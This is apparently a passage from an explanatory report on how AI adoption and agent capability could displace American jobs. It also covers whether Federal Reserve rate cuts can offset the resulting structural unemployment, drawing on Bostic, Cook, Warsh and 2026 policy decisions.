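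Other surveys give very different figures for AI use. Gallup's November 2026 report *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* found that 53 per cent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it every day. Yotzov and colleagues found that 78 per cent of American firms were using AI when the Census Bureau's figure was below 20 per cent. They used a broader definition and surveyed senior managers, who may know about uses that the person filling in a Census form does not. Large firms are more likely to adopt AI, so the share of workers at firms that use it is also higher than the share of firms that use it.

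None of these figures measures how much work AI has taken over. A firm counts as a user whether one manager drafts letters with a chatbot or the firm has handed its billing to an AI agent. Executives in the international survey personally used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and 28 per cent did not use it at all. Gallup's 16 per cent is probably the most useful figure, because a tool that someone opens a few times a year is unlikely to make a job unnecessary.

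### What agents can do, and at what cost

Scores on standard AI tests have risen so quickly that they are no longer much help in judging whether a model could do a particular job. The research group Epoch AI therefore tried six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. It published its findings on 17 November 2026 in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. No model met the standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent. However, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

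A score of 82 per cent does not mean a model can take over 82 per cent of a researcher's job, because someone still has to find and fix its errors, which may take nearly as long as doing the task. In Epoch's research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so having a model check the results would not solve the problem. But Epoch's work is demanding, and an employer can replace a billing clerk with AI long before AI meets the standard of a research group.

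Cost is becoming less of an obstacle. In September 2026 Epoch estimated that the price of reaching a given test score was falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

Falling prices make less difference once the software is cheap. Suppose an hour of a clerk's work costs $40, and an agent can do the same work for $20 of computing plus $15 of a colleague's time to check it. The employer saves $5, which hardly justifies the trouble of switching. If the price of computing falls 13-fold over the next year, to about $1.50, the saving rises to over $23. Another 13-fold fall the year after adds only about $1.40 to the saving. Nearly all the remaining cost is then the colleague's time, so the agent's reliability matters far more than its price.

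Neil Thompson, another MIT economist on the Goldman podcast, made a similar point about reliability. AI can do far more than a spreadsheet, but it sometimes makes mistakes, while nobody worries that a spreadsheet will multiply wrongly. This makes it easier for a firm to use AI as a helper than to build it into a process and let it run without checking it.

### Adoption or capability

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, expects much faster change than any of the economists. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026 reports that all its authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slowed development a great deal. Before the update, even the author who expected such AI soonest had given only even odds of its arriving before 2029. The authors put the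 chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

These are forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and they contain no number of jobs. To see how they relate to the economists' numbers, it helps to split displacement into three parts:

share of jobs displaced = share of work AI can do × share of that work for which employers use it × jobs lost for each unit of work AI takes over

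In January, Briggs and Dong estimated that AI could automate 25 per cent of all working hours. If adoption is full, their forecast that 6 to 7 per cent of jobs will be displaced implies that employers cut about one job for every four jobs' worth of work that AI does, a ratio of about 0.26, though they did not calculate it this way. At the same ratio, if adoption reaches only half of that work, about 3 per cent of jobs would be lost.

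If the AI Futures Project is right and AI comes to outdo every expert, it could do roughly half of American work without better robots, since Acemoglu says physical tasks make up about half. If every firm adopted it and employers still cut 0.26 jobs for each job's worth of work it did, 13 per cent of jobs, or about 21 million, would be displaced. If they cut a whole job instead, the figure would be 50 per cent, or 80 million. That is an upper limit that nobody forecasts. Even AI this capable would displace few people if few firms used it, so most of the disagreement is about how widely firms will adopt AI and how many jobs they will cut for the work it does.

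History supports economists who base their estimates on adoption. Barr notes that factories gained fully from electricity only after their owners redesigned them, which took decades. Thompson says firms have automated only a fraction of the routine tasks that computers could have done in the 1980s. An AI system needs access to the right information, such as a patient's private records, and must be worth the cost of building and running. Acemoglu says most employers still lack reliable, easy-to-use AI applications for their kind of work. He thinks programming is an exception partly because programmers know how to instruct AI and check its output.

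Thompson also explains why the last number need not be close to one. Satellite navigation automated the hardest part of a taxi driver's job, knowing the routes. Many more people could then do the work, and there are now far more drivers, at lower pay. Spell-checkers took over the easiest part of proofreading, and there are now fewer proofreaders, who earn more.

The best argument for starting from capability is that past adoption rates describe tools that could not finish a job by themselves. The model by Demirer and colleagues shows how employers could respond suddenly to better agents. AI good enough to replace researchers could presumably also write the applications that Acemoglu finds missing and connect them to a firm's records. The old ratio between productivity and job losses comes from technologies that left plenty of new tasks to people. If AI can also do the new tasks, that ratio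 is too low. Thompson concedes that AI works more like a person than earlier technologies did, and that this is a reason to worry a little more.

However, the AI Futures Project's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one AI laboratory. Its staff are the world's most expert users, work almost entirely on computers, and can test much of what AI produces within minutes. Conditions are very different in an accounts office with 20-year-old software and clients who dispute their bills. Even if the group is right about 2027, such an office could take several more years to change how it works.

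The forecasts based on adoption are more reliable for the next two or three years, and they suggest a loss of one to three million American jobs, much of it through positions left unfilled. They are much less reliable for the 2030s, because they assume AI will keep affecting jobs the way older technologies did. Bostic's "eventually" covers both periods. If the faster forecasts are right, the Census Bureau's count of firms using AI will give little warning, because a firm that already uses AI to write letters will not be counted again when an AI agent takes over its accounts.

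## Unemployment that lower interest rates may not cure

Central banks usually respond to rising unemployment by cutting interest rates. In his last week in office, Bostic argued that this might not work if AI was the cause. Business Recorder's *Bostic says Fed cannot offset possible rise in structural unemployment* (2026) carries his Reuters interview, dated 24 February.

Bostic thought the United States might be entering a period in which employers needed fewer workers than before. This would cause structural unemployment, which comes from lasting changes in which workers employers need rather than from a temporary fall in spending. It would also raise the natural rate of unemployment, the rate a central bank considers consistent with stable inflation. Cutting interest rates to push unemployment back below that rate would then mainly raise prices. Inflation was already about a percentage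 point above the Federal Reserve's 2 per cent target, so he concluded that interest rates did not need to fall much further, if at all.

### What a rate cut does

The Federal Reserve sets a target range for the federal funds rate, which banks pay each other for overnight loans. When it lowers the range, mortgages, car loans and business loans tend to become cheaper. People and firms borrow and spend more, and over the following year or two employers hire more workers to meet the extra demand.

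Suppose a furniture factory has laid off 20 upholsterers because orders have dropped. Cheaper mortgages lead more people to move house, some of them buy sofas, and the factory calls the upholsterers back. They know the work, and their benches are still there. The factory can fill the new orders without hiring anyone away from a competitor, so it has little reason to raise wages or prices.

Suppose an insurer has left 20 claims posts unfilled because an AI agent does the work. A rate cut may bring the insurer more customers, but the agent can process their claims too. Much of the extra spending goes to other businesses, such as builders and clinics, which look for electricians and nurses. Most electricians and nurses already have jobs, so employers bid up their pay and raise prices to cover the cost. The people who would have processed claims are still looking for work.

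Lower interest rates would still help some displaced workers, because employers are more likely to train people when applicants are scarce. A clinic that cannot find an experienced receptionist, for example, may train someone who used to process claims. But lower rates would cause more inflation for each person who finds a job than if weak demand had caused their unemployment.

### Why the natural rate might rise

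Bostic's first step, from employers needing fewer workers to a higher natural rate, holds only if displaced workers have trouble moving to other jobs even when employers elsewhere are hiring normally. Farms employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employ less than 2 per cent today, but unemployment has not risen to match because people found other work.

The natural rate could rise even if only a minority of newly unemployed people took longer to find work. If 1.2 per cent of employed people become unemployed each month, as in the earlier flow example, the average job search lasts about 3.7 months at a natural rate of 4.2 per cent and about 4.4 months at 5 per cent. One in ten newly unemployed people could account for the whole increase if they took about 11 months to find work while everyone else found it as fast as before.

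Displacement could also lower the natural rate of unemployment. Workers who fear that software could do their jobs may ask for smaller raises, and employers can then hire more people before rising wages push up prices. Bostic did not discuss this possibility in the published interview.

### One unemployment rate, two readings

Unemployment was 4.3 per cent in January 2026, and the median Federal Reserve official put its long-run level at 4.2 per cent. On those figures the country was very close to full employment. Bostic argued that after a structural change "the same number is actually sending a different message", so a later rise to 5 per cent might not mean what it would have meant before the change.

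A simple rule shows how much the reading matters. It is a common version of one that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993:

interest rate = 1 + inflation + ½ × (inflation − 2) + (natural rate − unemployment)

The 1 is an assumed neutral rate, the interest rate after inflation that neither speeds up nor slows the economy. With inflation at 3 per cent, the rule gives 4.4 per cent for January. The table shows the result once unemployment reaches 5 per cent.

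| | Natural rate still 4.2% | Natural rate now 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment above the natural rate | 0.8 points | None |
| People whom more spending could put to work without adding to inflation | About 1.3 million | None |
| Interest rate under the rule | 3.7% | 4.5% |
| Change from January | Cut of 0.7 points | Rise of 0.1 points |

Officials do not follow such rules mechanically, and the actual rate in January was below 4.4 per cent. The important figure is the difference between the columns, which equals about three ordinary rate cuts.

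Either reading could be wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that inflation rises by 0.3 points a year for each point by which unemployment is below the natural rate, and falls at the same pace when unemployment is above it. If the natural rate is really 5 per cent but officials hold unemployment at 4.2, inflation rises by about a quarter of a point a year. After four years it has gone from 3 to 4 per cent, and reversing that increase takes two years of unemployment at about 6.6 per cent. Bostic warned of this kind of situation, with unemployment and inflation both moving in the wrong direction.

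If the natural rate is 4.2 per cent but officials leave unemployment at 5 per cent, about 1.3 million people are out of work unnecessarily. Inflation falls by a quarter of a point a year, which helps when it starts above target. The second mistake is therefore less damaging for the Federal Reserve than it would be with inflation at 2 per cent, but the people without jobs bear most of the harm.

### What officials watch instead

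No survey can measure the natural rate of unemployment directly, because it depends on what inflation *would* do at a different level of unemployment. Every three months, each Federal Reserve official estimates where unemployment would settle if nothing else disturbed the economy. The median estimate stayed at 4.2 per cent from March 2025 to March 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Longer Run FOMC Summary of Economic Projections for the Civilian Unemployment Rate* (2026), and Yardeni Research's *FOMC SEP Monitor* (2026) shows the same figure for June. As a group, officials had not adopted Bostic's view that the natural rate might be rising.

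Inflation is a poor guide to the natural rate in a year like 2026. In the example, a mistaken estimate changed inflation by a quarter of a percentage point a year. Between March and June 2026, Yardeni Research shows, officials raised their median forecast of that year's inflation from 2.7 to 3.6 per cent. According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for September, its staff attributed the past year's increase in inflation mostly to tariffs, to energy and other costs linked to conflict abroad, and to higher prices for consumer technology. An error about the natural rate would be almost impossible to detect among changes of that size.

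Wage growth is better evidence of whether the natural rate of unemployment has risen. Unemployment averaged 4.1 per cent in July and August, 0.3 percentage points lower than in the second half of 2025, yet Federal Reserve staff found that hourly earnings rose 3.1 per cent over the year to August, more slowly than a year earlier. By November unemployment had fallen slightly further, and wage growth had not picked up. If the natural rate had already risen to 5 per cent, employers would probably have been bidding up pay by then.

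Job openings also help distinguish weak demand from a mismatch between workers and jobs. In an ordinary slump, openings fall as unemployment rises. In a mismatch, both can be high at once, as when clinics advertise for nurses while claims clerks look for office work. In 2026 openings rose and unemployment fell, as usually happens when demand improves. These figures don't rule out a mismatch in a few occupations, but they give little sign of one big enough to change the national natural rate of unemployment.

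Officials also look at particular groups of workers, whose difficulties can support opposite policies depending on the cause. Bostic said the Federal Reserve had cut rates three times in 2025 because of weakness in "niches", including recent graduates and African-American workers. Business Recorder also cites graduates' difficulties as a possible sign that a lasting shift has begun. Rate cuts were a sensible way to help graduates if employers were temporarily short of customers, but they would have helped less and added more to inflation if AI had taken over entry-level work.

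### Cook's agreement with Bostic

Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor who studied innovation as an academic, reached much the same conclusion on the day Reuters published the interview. In *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel*, Cook (2026) considered a productivity boom in which the economy keeps growing while workers lose jobs and search for new ones. In such a boom, she said, "a rise in unemployment may not indicate increased slack". Slack means people and equipment that more spending could put to use. Without it, cutting rates to reduce unemployment would increase inflationary pressure, and officials would have to choose between lower unemployment and stable prices.

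Cook was cautious about how far this had gone, pointing to lower demand for programmers and higher unemployment among recent graduates, but also to low layoffs and low overall unemployment. She was concerned partly that AI might displace people before it created jobs for them. Curran (2026) reports in *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss* that, in the discussion afterwards, Cook said AI's impact could take five to ten years to appear in economy-wide productivity figures. The same day, another governor, Christopher Waller, said a widely read report on AI's risks overstated job losses.

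By the autumn, Cook was more worried about prices. She returned to the subject at Oakland Tech Week in *Speech by Governor Cook on an update on AI and the economy* (Cook, 2026). Irwin (2026) reports in *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term* that she expected AI to keep adding to inflation in the near term and to bring modest relief within a few years. Eastmoney's Chinese account of the speech, *美联储库克：AI虽有望带来生产率提升 但短期难遏通胀* (2026), adds that she warned the pressure could spread through the whole economy.

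Building data centres uses chips, copper and electricity now, while the savings from AI arrive later. *Fed's Cook sees AI inflationary push as a top 2027 risk* (Saphir, 2026) reports that, three days after the Oakland speech, Cook said she worried about when the productivity gains would come and where the next shortages would be. This strengthens Bostic's case against rate cuts, because AI could raise prices in the same years that it displaces workers. But the price increases come from construction and investment, so they are not evidence that the natural rate of unemployment has risen.

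### Warsh's case for lower rates

Kevin Warsh, then President Trump's nominee to lead the Federal Reserve, had instead argued that interest rates could come down because an AI productivity boom would let the economy produce more without adding to inflation.

If pay rises by 3.5 per cent a year and output per hour by 1.5 per cent, the labour cost of each product rises by about 2 per cent, in line with the inflation target. If AI lifts productivity growth to 2.5 per cent and pay rises no faster, that cost rises by only about 1 per cent. The Federal Reserve could then let spending grow faster, which would bring firms the extra sales they need to keep the same staff.

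Bostic and Warsh could both be partly right. Suppose AI would let the country produce 2 per cent more if everyone kept working, but 1 per cent of workers cannot do any of the jobs that extra spending creates. Output can then rise by only about 1 per cent, which still leaves room for more spending, but half as much as the productivity figures suggest, and those workers remain unemployed. The amount of room depends on how easily displaced workers can change occupation, which neither productivity nor inflation figures measure.

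Philip Jefferson, the Federal Reserve's vice chair, raised a different difficulty in November 2026. Rugaber quotes him saying that permanently faster productivity growth may make firms want to invest more, increasing their demand for funding. That would push interest rates up over time even if inflation fell. Cook had made a similar point in February about investment in data centres and chips, although she thought the effect could later reverse, partly because of inequality. Well-off people spend less of each extra dollar, so if AI shifts more of the country's income to them, total spending may be weaker and the economy may need lower rates.

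Warsh's argument is strongest if the productivity gains from AI have already arrived. Research so far finds that AI has contributed little to productivity, which supports Cook's timing better than Warsh's. Warsh did not repeat the case for lower rates when he presented his scenarios in San Francisco in November. Rugaber notes that Warsh did not mention inflation either, although many of his colleagues blamed data centres for part of it.

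### The cost of waiting

The main danger in following Bostic's advice too readily is that weak spending can itself cause structural unemployment. People who are out of work for a year lose practice and contacts, employers become wary of them, and some stop looking for work. They may still be hard to employ when demand recovers, even though they lost their jobs only because customers stopped buying. Economists call this hysteresis. If the Federal Reserve wrongly decides that unemployment is already structural and refuses to cut rates, it can help cause this lasting unemployment.

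Officials' estimates after the Great Recession are a reason to be careful about concluding that lost jobs are gone for good. The midpoint between their highest and lowest estimates of long-run unemployment, which the St. Louis Fed publishes, rose from 5.0 per cent in February 2009 to 5.65 per cent in May 2010, when unemployment was close to 10 per cent. But unemployment fell to 3.5 per cent by late 2019 with inflation still below 2 per cent, and by June 2026 the midpoint was 4.15 per cent.

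An increase in the estimated natural rate during a slump is therefore weak evidence of a lasting change. If officials in the 2010s had insisted on keeping unemployment above 5.65 per cent, they would have needlessly left millions of people out of work. A long period of strong demand brought many of them back into jobs, including some whom employers would earlier have considered unsuitable.

This precedent is less comforting in 2026 for two reasons. Inflation was low throughout that recovery, so the Federal Reserve could keep rates down and see how far unemployment would fall. Inflation has now been above target for more than five years, so a similar experiment would be riskier. The recovery also took about ten years, and routine jobs did not return. Strong demand got many people back to work, but often in different occupations.

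Both kinds of mistake would hurt graduates who can't find work. They would miss out on early career experience during a slump that officials could have shortened. If rate cuts mostly raised prices, graduates would still be unemployed and would also pay more for rent and food.

### Federal Reserve decisions in 2026

The Federal Reserve has not yet faced the problem Bostic described, because unemployment fell in 2026. After three cuts in late 2025, the Federal Open Market Committee left its target range at 3.5 to 3.75 per cent until September 2026, when it voted unanimously to raise the range to 3.75 to 4 per cent. This was the first increase in three years (Mueller, 2026, *Warsh breaks with Trump to raise rates*).

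In *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*, Warsh (2026) attributed the decision almost entirely to inflation, which he put at about 3.6 per cent. He said that unemployment was low, job openings and weekly hours were rising, and claims for jobless benefits were consistent with full employment. He also said productivity growth was strong, but this did not lead him to favour lower rates. The committee's median forecast had unemployment staying at about 4.1 per cent. In March, officials had expected it to end the year at 4.4 per cent.

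The committee left rates unchanged on 28 October, but Cook and Beth Hammack, president of the Cleveland Fed, voted for another increase (Gioino, 2026, *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*). Earlier that month, Cook had explained that she no longer assumed the Federal Reserve should ignore price rises caused by shortages, because recent shortages had affected prices for surprisingly long. She acknowledged that higher rates cannot produce more oil and may reduce employment.

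The economy lost 6,000 jobs in November, which complicated the committee's next decision on interest rates. *Fed seen sticking to rate hike next week* (Saphir, 2026) reports that investors still expected the committee to raise the range to between 4 and 4.25 per cent at its meeting on 8 and 9 December, but now expected two further increases in 2027 instead of three. *What does the weak jobs report mean for interest rates?* (ABC News, 2026) points out that a rise would risk slowing hiring. A rise could also make AI's effect on hiring harder to see.

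Bostic's advice not to cut interest rates much further looks sound in hindsight, but mostly for reasons other than the one he emphasised. Tariffs, energy and data-centre construction raised inflation, but unemployment is at 4.0 per cent and wages are growing slowly, so there is no sign that the natural rate of unemployment has risen.

### What elected governments can do

A central bank sets one interest rate for the whole country and cannot target it at a single occupation, such as claims clerks. Business Recorder notes that responding to a structural fall in demand for labour has traditionally been the job of elected officials, who decide on jobless benefits and retraining. Cook likewise thought education and workforce policy might be better suited to the problem because governments can direct such policy at the people affected.

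Jobless benefits give displaced workers an income while they search and keep them spending. The American system suits layoffs better than the quiet displacement Bostic describes. States generally require recent earnings, so a graduate who hasn't found a job gets nothing, and people who quit usually don't qualify either. Most states pay for at most 26 weeks. The displaced workers in the earlier example, who needed 11 months to find a job, would run out of benefits about halfway through. Extending benefits would help them, but it might also lead some people to search for longer, which would raise the natural rate a little.

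Retraining addresses structural unemployment more directly, because it can teach a claims clerk the skills a clinic is hiring for. If it works, it lowers the natural rate of unemployment, so the Federal Reserve can allow more spending without adding to inflation. But it is hard to find people who were never hired and to know which skills will last.

Governments could also change taxes that make workers expensive compared with software. American employers pay a payroll tax of 7.65 per cent on most wages. In the earlier example, a clerk cost $40 an hour and an AI agent $35, including $15 for a colleague's time. If the $40 and the $15 include the tax, abolishing it would reduce the employer's saving from $5 to about $3.20, and some employers would then hire a clerk again. But if computing fell from $20 an hour to $1.50, the saving would be over $21 even without the tax, and hardly any employers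 would do so. The tax also pays for Social Security and Medicare, so Congress would have to replace that money, perhaps by taxing the profits of firms that gain from AI.
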